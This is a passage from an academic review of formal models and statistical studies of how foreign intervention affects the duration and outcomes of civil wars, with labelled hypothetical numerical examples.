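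A numerical example shows why risk preference matters. Suppose a share *x* of the prize is worth x² to the rebels, and the rest is worth (1 − x)² to the government. Half the prize is then worth only 0.25 to either side. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

In this example, each side values a share of the prize at the square of its size, and fighting lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.1. If the rebels have a 10 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to them, so they will accept any share. War is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the government, which will concede a share of up to 0.11. A deal is possible, although it is close to surrender for the rebels. If a patron raises the rebels' chance to 50 per cent, war is worth 0.4 to each side. Each side then needs a share of at least 0.63, because 0.63² is about 0.4. The government will therefore concede at most 0.37, which is less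 than the rebels will accept, so no deal is possible.

It takes very little aid to reach this point. With these numbers, no acceptable deal remains once the rebels' chance of winning passes about 11 per cent, and deals become possible again only above about 89 per cent. A patron would have to bring the rebels close to certain victory before the government preferred to settle.

The result depends on the parties' attitudes toward risk. The table shows the deals that both sides would prefer to war under three assumptions about those attitudes. The risk-averse parties in the first row value a share at its square root, so they prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of everything.

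| Attitude to risk | Rebels' share if their chance is 10% | Rebels' share if their chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 0 to 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| Risk-neutral | 0 to 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Risk-preferring | 0 to 0.11 | no deal |

Aid that creates a balance of power makes a deal easier to find if the parties are risk-averse, but changes only the terms if they are risk-neutral, as in the basic bargaining model. In *Changing capabilities, uncertainty, and the risk of war in crisis bargaining*, Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay explain that the overall effect of extra power is hard to guess because a stronger country demands more, but its opponent has a reason to concede more. Kydd reports their result that a balance of power makes war least likely when the parties are risk-averse. He accepts that most states may be risk-averse in dealing with each other, but disputes that the parties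 to civil wars are.

In Kydd's full model, the government makes one offer without knowing how bad war would be for the rebels. Aid makes fighting more attractive to the rebels but also leads the government to offer more. If the parties are risk-neutral and indifferent to atrocities, the two effects cancel out and the chance of war stays the same. If they prefer risk, weak rebels gain little from a slightly better offer, while each small concession leaves the government much worse off. The offer then barely improves, and war becomes more likely.

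For very weak rebels, the warning about aid holds even without a preference for risk, because the cancelling-out does not occur when the government offers no concession. The model assumes that the rebels' cost of war could be anything from zero to the full value of the prize. If war costs the government a tenth of the prize, a risk-neutral government offers nothing until the rebels' chance of winning reaches 45 per cent, because a concession would mostly go to rebels who were not going to fight anyway. Below that point, aid that raises the rebels' chance of winning from 20 to 40 per cent also raises the chance of war from 20 to 40 per cent.

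The model has only one round of bargaining, so it shows under what conditions the sides fail to agree, and the conclusion about longer wars extends the model. As evidence, Kydd uses a dataset by the political scientist Monica Toft, in which wars that ended in victory lasted about six years on average and wars that ended in negotiation lasted 15. This comparison only weakly supports the claim, because if the sides negotiate only after years of failing to win, long wars will end in settlements whether or not a balance of power made them long.

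### Stalemates that hurt

The opposing view is that a balance of power helps to end wars because it convinces both sides that they cannot win. Zartman's theory focuses on the timing of negotiations, while the older approach, as he explains in *Ripeness* (2000), holds that success depends mainly on the substance of the proposals. In *Negotiation and Conflict Management* (2007), he argues that parties become open to negotiation when they perceive a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, defines such a stalemate as a conflict in which neither side can escalate to victory and the deadlock is painful to both. Its guidance encourages practitioners to help create openings for negotiation when they do not arise by themselves.

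A defender of this theory can reply to Kydd that a hurting stalemate requires pain as well as military balance. In the example with even odds and risk-preferring parties, a cost of 0.1 each is too low. If war cost each side 0.25, it would be worth only 0.25 to each, the same as half the prize, and an equal split would become acceptable. At any higher cost, both sides would strictly prefer the split to war.

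This reply offers little support for arming the weaker side to force negotiations. Weapons may create the stalemate, but money, supplies and sanctuary make it less painful. If two patrons absorb their clients' losses, the clients can remain deadlocked for years without reaching the point at which Zartman expects them to talk. The two theories agree more on this point than their dispute suggests.

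Zartman calls the hurting stalemate necessary but insufficient for negotiations to begin, because the two sides also need a way out. If incumbents reject compromise because they expect to lose everything later, a believable guarantee would raise the value of half the country from 0.25 towards 0.5. In the original example, a value above 0.4 would be enough for a deal, even with costs of only 0.1. The theory is hard to use for forecasting because it depends on what both sides perceive, which outsiders may learn only when the sides agree to talk.

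### Aid to rebels and atrocities by the government

Aid can also change how the government fights. Kydd assumes that a government can improve its chance of victory by attacking civilians associated with the rebels, at some cost to itself. Let *m_g* and *m_r* be the two sides' military strength, *h* the aid to the rebels, and α the level of atrocities, from 0 to 1. The government's chance of winning is

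(m_g + α) / (m_g + α + m_r + h)

Each unit of atrocities costs the government *k*. If it weighs this cost against the better chance of winning, it chooses

α = √((m_r + h) / k) − (m_g + m_r + h)

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose *m_g* is 0.2, *m_r* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5. Without aid, the government chooses an atrocity level of 0.15 and the rebels have a 22 per cent chance of winning. Aid of 0.2 would raise that chance to 46 per cent if the government did not react. But it raises atrocities to 0.27, which holds the rebels' chance down to 39 per cent.

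The government commits more atrocities as its lead shrinks because each extra unit of strength now adds more to its chance of winning. This continues until the two sides are equally strong, after which further aid reduces atrocities. Aid meant only to balance the two sides therefore stops at the point where the model predicts the most atrocities.

Kydd favours tying punishment to the atrocities themselves, for example through air strikes on regime members' assets. If such strikes imposed a penalty of 0.25 per unit of atrocities in the example with aid, the government would cut atrocities from 0.27 to 0.13. The rebels' chance of winning would rise to 47 per cent, so the policy could also encourage them to keep fighting. Kydd expects it to save lives on balance if atrocities are not decisive for the government and if the rebels care little about civilian deaths, since such rebels would have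 fought on anyway.

All of this depends on atrocities making the government stronger. If atrocities drive neutral civilians to join the rebels, a government losing ground has less reason to commit them. Kydd uses the model to interpret American options in Syria. Aid did accompany a long war with many atrocities there, but this does not test the model, because the war had many other causes.

The model also suggests why rival patrons may both intervene. Kydd considers two outside powers that back opposite sides, and assumes that the war continues if both or neither intervene, because power is then balanced. If only one intervenes, its side wins and the war ends. Suppose each patron gains 5 if its side wins, loses 5 if its side is defeated, and loses 2 if the war continues, and that intervening lowers its payoff by 1. If its rival stays out, a patron gets 4 by intervening and −2 by staying out.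 If its rival intervenes, the patron gets −3 by intervening too and −5 by staying out. Both therefore intervene and get −3 each. If neither had intervened, the war would still have continued, but each would have got −2. A patron that cares less about who wins may stay out, which lets the other decide the outcome.

### Waiting for the other side to quit

Robert Powell's *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017) models a patron's decision about taking sides as part of the war itself. In a war of attrition, both sides suffer losses for as long as they fight, and the war ends when one of them gives up. Neither knows how determined the other is. Powell adds a patron that can take sides. It cares which combatant wins, and if it has taken a side, it wants to be on the winning one. It also gains or loses for as long as the fighting lasts, so a neighbour has a reason to let the war continue if it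 profits from smuggling, or to end it if it is receiving refugees.

The standard war of attrition, which has no third party, helps show how outside support can affect duration. Suppose the prize is worth 1, each month of war costs each side 0.02, and each side has a 20 per cent chance of being the kind that never quits. A less determined side will stay in for another month only if its opponent is likely enough to quit, and with a monthly cost of 0.02 that likelihood has to be 2 per cent. The same holds for the opponent, so the war ends with a hazard of 4 per cent a month.

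If a patron halves one side's costs, that side can wait longer, so many less determined opponents give up immediately. The opponents who remain quit more slowly than before, because a 1 per cent monthly chance of their quitting is now enough to make waiting worthwhile for the supported side. The table compares this with other kinds of help.

| Support | Wars that end when support arrives | Monthly hazard for the rest | Wars that last over four years |
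|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 4% | 1 in 7 |
| A patron halves one side's costs | 55% | 3% | 1 in 10 |
| A patron doubles the enemy's costs | 55% | 6% | 1 in 25 |
| Rival patrons halve both sides' costs | none | 2% | 4 in 10 |

In this example, help for one side shortens the typical war. If the help is a subsidy, however, wars that continue after it arrives end more slowly than they would have without it. Bombing the enemy shortens the typical war and also the wars that continue after the bombing starts. Matched subsidies to the two sides give neither a reason to quit at once, and they halve the rate at which wars end. A researcher who compared only wars still going on some months after the support arrived would conclude that a one-sided subsidy lengthens wars, even though it ended more than half of them immediately.

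The subsidised side wins 69 per cent of all wars in the example, compared with 48 per cent when neither side has help. Yet once the first wave of opponents has quit, the subsidised side is more likely than its opponent to give up. An opponent that is still fighting has a 45 per cent chance of being the kind that never quits, while the chance that the subsidised side is of that kind is still 20 per cent.

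Powell describes a "boomerang" effect, which tends to make a third party's choice of side unpredictable and coalitions unstable. If everyone expects a patron to back the government, the less determined rebels drop out early. The rebels who remain look tougher, and a patron that wants to be on the winning side has more reason to choose them. Powell also warns that the effect of intervention is difficult to estimate from data on actual wars, because the patron's decision depends on how the war is going.

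### Enough help to decide the war

*Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) presents a model centred on conquest, which war-of-attrition models leave out. It builds on equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester used to describe how two armies wear each other down. Two forces, Blue and Red, capture populated regions from each other, and each fights better where the local people support it. The model does not include bargaining.

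Let *S* be the share of the population that supports Blue. Let *r_S* be Blue's rate of capturing regions that support it, divided by Red's rate of capturing those same regions. Let *r_C* be the equivalent ratio for Red in the regions that support Red. Blue wins if

r_C < S / (1 − S)

and Red wins if r_S < (1 − S) / S. Otherwise the front lines settle into a stalemate. The initial size of the forces makes no difference, provided that each starts with some presence in friendly territory.

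Suppose 40 per cent of the people support Blue, *r_S* is 0.8 and *r_C* is 3. Blue needs an *r_S* of at least 1.5 to survive, so it loses without help. A patron that supplies training, intelligence or better weapons can prevent defeat by multiplying Blue's effectiveness in friendly regions by about 1.9. For Blue to win, its effectiveness in hostile regions must be multiplied by more than 4.5. Help between these levels produces a stalemate instead of a defeat. Support for the weaker side therefore prolongs the war unless it is large enough for that side to win.

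In this model, a patron that joins the fighting directly, for example with aircraft the enemy cannot shoot down, guarantees that its side will not lose. Firepower in friendly regions only prevents defeat. To bring victory, the patron's firepower in enemy regions must exceed a threshold. This threshold is lower if the patron's side has more popular support or fights better in those regions, and higher if the enemy fights better there. With enough firepower in enemy regions, even a force with few supporters and limited skill can win.

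Atkinson and colleagues leave support for both sides to later work, but their equations suggest that if each patron improved its client's performance by the same factor everywhere, both ratios would stay the same, and so would the final outcome. If the patrons mainly helped their clients to recover and hold friendly regions, both ratios would rise and a stalemate would become more likely.

In June 2011, they applied the model to Libya. NATO's air strikes had saved the rebels from defeat, but the rebels had made little progress in areas loyal to Muammar Gaddafi, so a long stalemate seemed most likely unless NATO shifted its effort to those areas. The rebels took Tripoli two months later. One reason they broke through may be that loyalties were less fixed than the basic model assumes. In another version of the model, people switch to whichever side seems to be winning, and no stalemate is stable,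 so help that tips the balance slightly can lead to a complete victory.

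## The first statistical studies of duration

In the formal models, outside support can make a civil war either longer or shorter, so only data on real wars can show which happens more often. Three statistical studies published between 2000 and 2004 became standard references on the question. Military help for rebels was associated with longer wars in one study and shorter wars in another, and had no clear effect in the third.

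### Regan's 150 conflicts

Regan (2002), in *Third-party Interventions and the Duration of Intrastate Conflicts*, followed 150 conflicts between 1945 and 1999 month by month, for a total of 13,048 months. Regan counted 1,036 outside interventions in 101 of the conflicts. Of the interventions, 608 favoured the government, 378 favoured the rebels and 50 were neutral.

Regan treated intervention as a form of conflict management, which ought to make wars shorter, but the conflicts with intervention lasted longer. After 48 months, about 37 per cent of conflicts without intervention were still under way, compared with about 60 per cent of those with it. If the chance of a conflict ending each month had been constant, it would have been about 2.1 per cent without intervention and 1.1 per cent with it. At those rates, the average war would last about four years without intervention and nearly eight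 with it, and the share of wars lasting a decade would rise from 8 to 28 per cent.

To separate the kinds of intervention, Regan used a Weibull model, in which the hazard follows a simple curve over the life of a war:

h(t) = λ × p × t^(p − 1)

If *p* is above 1, wars become steadily more likely to end as they go on, and if it is below 1, steadily less likely. In Regan's results, a coefficient β multiplies a war's expected length by exp(β), so a positive coefficient means a longer war. The coefficients in the table come from a manuscript version of the article. The first three rows come from one model and the last two from another.

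| Intervention | Coefficient | Expected length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Military, before allowing for bias | 11.3 | 81,000 |
| Adjustment if the intervention takes a side | −10.9 | 0.00002 |
| Military and taking a side (sum of the two) | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Military, for the government | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| Military, for the rebels | 0.53 | 1.7 |

The figure of 11.3 is weaker evidence that military intervention prolongs wars than it appears, because it applies on its own only to interventions that took no side. About 95 per cent of the interventions in the data took a side, and for those the adjustment of −10.9 cancels almost all of the effect. When Regan estimated military help for governments and for rebels separately, neither coefficient was statistically significant, and the one for governments was practically zero. The coefficients that indicate much longer wars are those for neutral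 interventions, economic interventions, and opposing interventions, in which outsiders back both sides.

Regan's conclusions are much broader than this. Mouritsen (2020), in *External Intervention and the Duration of Civil Wars*, a student paper that reviews these studies, quotes the published article as concluding that a military or economic intervention "greatly increases the expected duration of a conflict". Regan also concluded that no mix of strategies made wars shorter. The coefficients are compatible with that second conclusion, since none shows that support for one side clearly shortens a war. They do not justify the claim that intervention greatly lengthens wars when applied to one-sided military help, which is the option most states able to send troops are considering.

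The estimated coefficient for rebels, 0.53, would mean wars 70 per cent longer. The data were too noisy to distinguish this large effect from no effect, but they didn't rule it out.

The manuscript and the published abstract both list 150 conflicts, 101 of them with interventions, but their start dates for the data differ by a year. Before publication, Regan cut a sentence about opposing interventions from the abstract but kept the finding in the article. Mouritsen reports the article's conclusion that a conflict with opposing interventions has almost no chance of ending in the next month.

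In both abstracts, Regan writes that taking a side is the only aspect of an intervention that "reduces the likelihood" of the conflict ending in the next month. Read literally, this means that biased interventions prolong wars, but in the next sentence he describes neutral interventions as less effective than biased ones. The coefficient of −10.9 fits the second sentence, so Regan probably meant "increases".

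### What a coefficient of 11 means

Taken literally, a coefficient of 11.3 would mean that intervention lengthens a 50-month war to more than 300,000 years, which is impossible. Estimates this large usually appear when few or no wars in the data ended during the months the researcher marked as having the intervention. The model then fits best with a hazard of zero, which no finite coefficient can produce, so the software stops at some very large number.

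It could easily happen by chance that no war ended in a month marked by a neutral intervention. Regan's 150 conflicts can have ended at most 150 times in 13,048 months, so the average hazard is no more than 1.15 per cent a month. If each of the 50 neutral interventions marks a single month and has no effect, the chance that none of those months contains the end of a war is at least 56 per cent.

The estimated effect of intervention can depend on which months a researcher marks as having intervention. In a hypothetical set of 100 wars, a patron sends troops in the tenth month and its side wins in the thirteenth. If the researcher marks only the month in which the troops arrive, the data contain 100 months with intervention and no endings, so intervention seems to prolong wars. If the researcher marks every month from the arrival onwards, the data contain 400 months with intervention and 100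 endings, a hazard of 25 per cent a month, so intervention seems to shorten them.

Coefficients near 11 are what one would expect if Regan marked interventions only in the month they began, or for a short time afterwards. They don't prove this, because a rare type of intervention can coincide with no endings under other coding rules too. They also don't show that neutral, economic and opposing interventions are harmless. The data contained too few endings to estimate the size of the effect, and the size of the coefficients doesn't measure the strength of the evidence.

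The usual warning sign in this situation is an enormous standard error, but some common methods of calculating standard errors can give a very small one for a coefficient that the data barely constrain. A result can then look huge and highly significant even though it rests on a handful of wars that happened not to end in particular months.

### Civil wars since 1820

Dylan Balch-Lindsay and Andrew Enterline's *Killing Time* (2000) covers civil wars from 1820 to 1992, including more than a century of wars before Regan's data begin. They also estimated hazards, but distinguished between interventions for the government, interventions for the opposition, and balanced interventions. They counted only military intervention. Parente points out in *The Impact of External Support on Intrastate Conflict* (2015) that this high threshold excludes less demanding kinds of support, which are far more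 common.

Balch-Lindsay and Enterline expected that helping either side would make that side more likely to win and so shorten the war. According to Mouritsen, they found instead that intervention for either the government or the opposition was associated with a lower hazard of the war ending, and therefore with longer wars. Balanced intervention also lowered the hazard, and Parente describes its effect as the largest.

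Balch-Lindsay and Enterline were cautious about their results for one-sided help because they suspected that many of the wars they had classified as one-sided had a second, unrecorded patron. When one outsider helps the government, another has a reason to help the rebels.

Relatively few such mistakes would hide a real effect. Suppose that wars without outside support have a hazard of 2 per cent a month, that help for one side doubles it to 4 per cent, and that help for both sides halves it to 1 per cent. A researcher labels three wars as having one-sided help, but in one of them both sides had a patron. On average, the two correctly labelled wars last 25 months each and the third lasts 100. That makes three endings in 150 months, or 2 per cent a month, the same hazard as for wars without support. With one war in three mislabelled, the shortening effect disappears, and with a higher share,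 one-sided help appears to prolong wars.

The mislabelled wars affect the result so much because they last so long. They make up only a third of the wars in this example but two-thirds of the months. Secret support is therefore a serious problem for any study of this kind, particularly if patrons are better at hiding help for rebels than help for governments.

Accounts of the finding on balanced intervention also conflict. Regan describes an earlier draft by Balch-Lindsay and Enterline as finding that balanced intervention made wars shorter. Later writers cite the published article as finding that it made them longer. Enterline and Christopher Linebarger, in their chapter in Mason and Mitchell, cite the article as evidence that intervention can prolong civil wars.

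The result may have changed between the draft and the article, or someone may have misread a minus sign. In a hazard model, a coefficient of −0.7 halves the chance that the war ends in any given period, which makes wars longer. In a duration model like Regan's, the same coefficient halves the length of the war. Someone used to one convention can easily read the other backwards, so readers of this literature need to check which one a table uses before comparing coefficients.

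### Military help for rebels and shorter wars

Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2004), in *On the Duration of Civil War*, studied large-scale conflicts from 1960 to 2000 and found that military intervention on the rebels' side made wars shorter. According to Mouritsen, they allowed intervention to change from month to month and found no significant effect for economic intervention or for military intervention on the government's side.

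This may be because rebels usually start with much less than the government. Parente argues that extra supplies are therefore worth more to them than to a state that can already raise its own. A rebel army with foreign troops beside it may capture the capital or frighten the government into a deal. The result fits less well with Kydd's argument that arming weak rebels creates a balance of power and prolongs the war. Both could be true if most military interventions for rebels were large enough to decide the war, as the Lanchester model requires, but the estimate does not show that they were.

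Collier and colleagues also found that wars were longer in countries with low incomes, high inequality and moderate ethnic division, and shorter when the prices of the country's main commodity exports fell. They used these results to compare three explanations of rebellion: rebels fight for what they will gain after victory, for what they can earn during the war, or because both armies are too optimistic to see that a deal would suit them better. They concluded that the evidence was consistent with the last two explanations but not the first. This casts some doubt on models in which rebels keep fighting because a patron has promised them a reward after victory, although the study's conclusion concerns rebellions in general, not only those with a sponsor.

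An earlier working paper, also titled *On the Duration of Civil War* (Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom, 2001), gives more detail about the method but has no variable for intervention. Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom analysed 52 wars that lasted just over seven years on average. They divided each war into phases and estimated a separate hazard for each phase, so the hazard could fall and then rise again. They also allowed for the possibility that some countries have lasting, unrecorded features that make their wars longer.

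The working paper includes one indirect measure of foreign involvement. If a neighbouring country was also at war, the hazard of peace was 47 per cent lower and the expected war 41 per cent longer. Rebels in such regions can shelter across a border, and hostile neighbours often arm each other's rebels. At the time, Sudan was supporting the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, and Uganda was supporting the Sudan People's Liberation Army. Collier and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. If hostile neighbours account for much of the effect, their support for rebels was associated with longer wars, the opposite of the finding about military intervention three years later. Both could be true, because shelter and weapons may keep a rebellion going without giving it any chance of winning, whereas an invading army can end the war.

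### Where the disagreement could come from

The table compares the three studies on the kinds of help that Regan and Collier and colleagues both examined.

| | Regan | Balch-Lindsay and Enterline | Collier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1945–1999 | 1820–1992 | 1960–2000 |
| Military help for the government | No clear effect | Longer wars | No clear effect |
| Military help for rebels | No clear effect | Longer wars | Shorter wars |
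| Economic intervention | Much longer wars | Not included | No clear effect |

Regan and Collier and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They agree about military help for governments. Regan's estimate for military help to rebels suggests longer wars, but it is too imprecise to contradict Collier and colleagues strongly. Their findings on economic intervention differ greatly, but if the large coefficients in Regan's model come from months in which no war happened to end, the difference may have little to do with economic aid.

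Some of the remaining difference could come from which wars each study includes. Sambanis (2004) warns in *What Is Civil War?* that this choice can make results unstable. Regan includes conflicts with at least 200 deaths, while Collier and colleagues study only large ones. Small conflicts are often short and probably attract fewer outside backers.

A hypothetical breakdown of Regan's 49 conflicts without intervention shows how much including small conflicts could matter. If 29 of them were small and lasted 20 months on average, and the other 20 were large wars that lasted 90, the overall average would be 49 months, about what the survival figures imply. On the same assumptions, the wars with intervention averaged about 94 months. Dropping the small conflicts would then leave an average of 90 months without intervention and 94 with it, so most of the apparent effect of intervention would be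 a difference between small and large wars.

Studies can also differ in what they count as a single war. In their working paper, Collier and colleagues count a country as at civil war for as long as any conflict within it continues. Ethiopia had up to six civil wars at once in the 1980s, so if foreign help had allowed one rebel movement to win quickly, the data would still have shown the country at war. This rule can't explain their finding that support shortens wars, because it makes such an effect harder to detect.

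Mouritsen classified each of 107 conflicts from 1946 to 2002 as a whole by whether it ever had outside intervention, and found with a plain linear regression that those with intervention lasted significantly longer. But classifying whole wars this way biases the comparison towards that result.

This bias can be large. Suppose that support has no effect, that every war has a 1 per cent chance of ending each month, and that a war without a patron has a 2 per cent chance of gaining one. About two-thirds of wars will then get a patron, as in Regan's data. After four years, about 24 per cent of the wars that never get a patron will still be going on, compared with about 81 per cent of those that do. This gap is larger than the one between 37 and 60 per cent in Regan's data, even though support has no effect. Real patrons often arrive early, which reduces the bias. If Regan's percentages also come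 from classifying each war by whether it ever had a patron, the bias could explain much of the difference between them.

Month-by-month data avoid this bias, but researchers must decide how long an intervention counts. In the war-of-attrition example, a study would find that the one-sided subsidy shortened wars if it counted only the first month of support, and that it prolonged them if it left that month out.

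The assumed shape of the hazard can also matter. In the 52 wars of the working paper, the chance of peace was fairly good in the first two years, lowest in the third and fourth, and then gradually recovered. A Weibull hazard cannot fall and then rise, so if patrons tended to be active in the third and fourth years, a Weibull model might attribute to them a low chance of peace that most wars have in those years anyway.

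How the hazard of a war ending changes over time is uncertain. In one version of Collier and colleagues' model, the hazard in the last phase they distinguish is slightly below its level in the first two years. In the version that allows for unrecorded differences between countries, it is more than five times that level. With 52 wars and more than a dozen explanatory variables, modelling choices that seem technical can have large effects on the estimates.

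In their 2001 paper, they found that inequality before the war had no significant effect on its length, but in their 2004 paper, using data from nearly the same years, they listed high inequality among the main causes of long wars. The revision may well have been an improvement, but it suggests how easily a finding from a sample of this size can appear or disappear. The finding on military help for rebels comes from the same line of research.

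The period also makes a difference. The working paper estimates that wars that began before 1980 had a hazard of peace about eight times higher than later ones, with a very wide margin of error. The unadjusted average durations are much closer, at 78 months for wars that began before 1980 and 105 months for those that began in the 1980s, some of which were still unfinished. If patrons also changed how they gave support around that time, a study that leaves out the date may confuse the effects of support with those of the period. Balch-Lindsay and Enterline's data run from the early nineteenth century to the end of the Cold War, so an average over the whole span may not describe any one period well.

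The studies also differ in what they include. In *External Interventions and the Duration of Civil Wars*, Elbadawi and Sambanis (2000) used the expected level of intervention instead of the actual level and found that it was associated with longer wars. Regan and Aysegul Aydin later added diplomacy to the analysis. These choices also bear on whether patrons tend to intervene in wars that would have been long anyway.

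Another explanation would hold even if all three studies had perfect data. A single hazard combines every kind of ending, so the effect of helping rebels depends on how wars would otherwise have ended. Such help might, for example, triple the rebels' monthly chance of winning, halve the government's, and leave the chance of a settlement unchanged.

In a small rebellion, the monthly chance of a government victory might be 1.8 per cent, with 0.1 per cent for a rebel victory and 0.1 per cent for a settlement. Help for the rebels lowers the total chance of the war ending each month from 2 to 1.3 per cent, so the average war grows from 50 to 77 months. In a large war with stronger rebels, the monthly chances might be 0.4 per cent for a government victory, 0.6 per cent for a rebel victory and 0.5 per cent for a settlement. The same help then raises the total from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent, and the average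 war shrinks from 67 to 40 months. Researchers would therefore find that support for rebels prolongs wars if they studied mostly small rebellions, and shortens them if they studied mostly large ones.

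## Studies that separate victory from settlement

A patron that backs the rebels hopes to make one ending more likely and another less likely. A single hazard rate for all endings can hide both effects, so some researchers use the competing risks method, which estimates separate hazards for government victory, rebel victory and negotiated settlement. The risks compete because a war that ends in one of these ways can no longer end in another.

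### Three hazards instead of one

Suppose that in each month of a war the government has a 0.5 per cent chance of winning, the rebels have a 0.2 per cent chance of winning, and the two sides have a 0.8 per cent chance of settling. The war then has a 1.5 per cent chance of ending each month and lasts 67 months on average. The probability of each ending is its monthly chance, or hazard, divided by the total, so the rebels win 0.2/1.5, or 13 per cent, of such wars.

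If a patron now backs the rebels, the monthly chances of government victory, rebel victory and settlement become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 per cent. The total falls to 1.3 per cent, so the average war lasts 77 months. The rebels' chance of eventual victory rises from 13 to 46 per cent, while the chance of a settlement falls from 53 to 31 per cent. A study of duration alone would find only that the war became about 15 per cent longer, and would miss the improvement in the rebels' chance of winning, which was the patron's aim.

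Researchers estimate each hazard by counting one kind of ending at a time. When they estimate the hazard of settlement, a war that the government won in month 30 contributes 30 months without a settlement and then leaves the sample, just like a war still going on when the data stopped. This gives the monthly chance of a settlement among wars still being fought. It doesn't show how long the two sides would have taken to settle if neither could have won, because rebels who lost in month 30 may have been less likely to reach a deal than those who survived.

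Support can also reduce the share of wars that end in a settlement without making settlements harder to reach. If a patron raised the rebels' monthly chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent and changed nothing else, that share would fall from 53 to 42 per cent because the rebels would more often win first. A smaller share of settlements is therefore a different finding from a lower hazard of settlement, although summaries of this literature often treat them as the same.

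The method needs a lot of data because it divides a small number of endings into even smaller groups. In the introduction to their book, Mason and Mitchell cite counts by Joakim Kreutz showing that 12 civil wars ended in a peace agreement and 82 in military victory between 1946 and 1989. From 1990 to 2005, there were 27 peace agreements and 20 victories. The 12 agreements in the earlier period are very few for estimating the effects of several kinds of support. Wars in which the fighting fades away fit none of the three categories.

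### Quicker victories and slower settlements

The best-known study of outside support that separates victory from settlement is *Third-Party Intervention and the Civil War Process* (2008), by Balch-Lindsay, Enterline and Joyce, which covers civil wars from 1816 to 1997. They found that intervention shortens the time until the supported side wins, and that intervention on either side lengthens the time until a negotiated settlement.

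In a later review, their chapter in Mason and Mitchell, Linebarger and Enterline describe the second finding differently. They write that support for the government makes a negotiated settlement more likely and brings it sooner. Balch-Lindsay and colleagues, who include Enterline, report in the original article that support for either side delays settlement, and the article is the better authority on its own results. The review's sentence would match the article if "negotiated settlement" were replaced with "government victory", so this is probably a slip. Linebarger and Enterline also cite the earlier *Killing Time* for the claim, but that study estimated a single hazard for all endings.

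The same chapter describes a 1999 study by T. David Mason and colleagues that supports the article's version. They found that intervention made a settlement less likely whichever side it favoured, but that this effect weakened over time. In wars that had gone on for years, intervention and settlement became more likely to occur together. This makes sense if support discourages compromise mainly by making victory seem possible, since even a well-supplied army may stop expecting to win after years of stalemate.

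These results help explain why studies of duration disagree. In the invented figures below, each patron doubles its own side's monthly chance of winning, halves the opponent's, and halves the chance of a settlement. The monthly chances without support are the same as in the first example.

| Support | Average length | Government wins | Rebels win | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 months | 33% | 13% | 53% |
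| For the government | 67 months | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| For the rebels | 95 months | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| For both sides | 111 months | 56% | 22% | 22% |

Outside support for a government doubles its chance of winning but does not change the average length of the war. A study that measured only duration would find no effect, as Collier and colleagues did for military help to governments.

The mix of endings would also differ between periods. More than half of the unsupported wars in the table end in settlement, roughly as in Kreutz's counts after 1990. Before 1990, settlements were rare. If the monthly chances were instead 0.9 per cent for a government victory, 0.4 per cent for a rebel victory and 0.2 per cent for a settlement, the same support for the government would shorten the average war from 67 to 48 months. Almost all the years Balch-Lindsay and colleagues studied come before settlements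 became common. Their separate findings on victory and settlement could hold for later wars even if the overall effect on duration did not.

### Help for governments

Governments seem to gain less from foreign troops than rebels do. In *The conditional impact of military intervention on internal armed conflict outcomes*, Sullivan and Karreth (2015) examined conflicts from 1945 to 2010 and found that armed intervention for the government improved its odds of a favourable outcome only when the rebels' fighting capacity matched or exceeded the state's.

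They argue that military force helps a side to win only if its main problem is a lack of conventional fighting capacity. A government facing a rebel army with tanks and fixed front lines may have this problem, and foreign brigades can solve it. A government facing small bands of guerrillas usually has more firepower than they do but has trouble finding them, and additional firepower doesn't help much with that.

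Sullivan and Karreth note that earlier studies had also found little evidence that intervention on a government's side made it more likely to win. This is hard to reconcile with Balch-Lindsay and colleagues' finding that support brings the backed side's victory sooner. If support raises the government's hazard of victory and lowers the hazard of settlement, the government should win a larger share of wars unless the rebels' chances rise as well. The two studies cover very different periods, which may explain some of the disagreement.

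In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Lyall and Wilson report that states routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but became increasingly less likely to do so in the twentieth. They attribute this mainly to the mechanisation of armies after the First World War. Soldiers who travel in vehicles and live on bases learn less from the local population than soldiers who march through villages and buy food there. An average over the years from 1816 to 1997 therefore combines a period when help for a government reinforced a method that worked with a period when the method often failed.

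According to the review in Mason and Mitchell, Lyall and Wilson found that intervention for the government backfired because the population saw it as illegitimate and gave the rebels more support. This explanation differs from mechanisation. If vehicles are the problem, a patron could send light infantry who live among the population, but that would not help if people object to foreign soldiers as such. Modern intervention forces are usually both foreign and mechanised, so the two explanations are difficult to separate in data on past wars.

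Stephen Gent argues that patrons tend to rescue governments already close to defeat, which could explain some of the apparent ineffectiveness of their support. If so, Sullivan and Karreth's positive finding is more impressive, because it concerns the wars in which governments were in the most trouble.

Even a well-chosen approach may work only for a limited time. In a 2013 study described in the review in Mason and Mitchell, Enterline and colleagues looked at outside powers that fought insurgents by trying to win over the population, and found that the strategy became less effective after about eight years. A patron that starts with heavy firepower and changes its approach later, as the United States did in Vietnam, may have used up much of that time.

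### Help for rebels, and for both sides

The evidence that support helps rebels win is stronger. Sullivan and Karreth found that direct military intervention on behalf of rebels had large effects on the outcome, and this finding held across their tests. It fits their argument about fighting capacity, because most rebels begin with far fewer weapons and trained soldiers than the state.

Clayton Thyne's 2009 work is an exception. Linebarger and Enterline report in their survey chapter that he found support from particularly weak patrons greatly reduced the rebels' odds of success, and they know of no other study with evidence that outside support makes a rebel victory less likely. The Lanchester model can explain why a little help would fail to bring victory, but not why it would make victory less likely than no help at all.

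Weak patrons may provoke the government without giving the rebels enough to resist its response. Or the rebels who accept help from a weak state may be those whom stronger states have already turned down. In that case, the patron's weakness is a sign of the rebels' poor prospects, and the support itself may do no harm. The overall finding on whether rebels won does not distinguish between these explanations.

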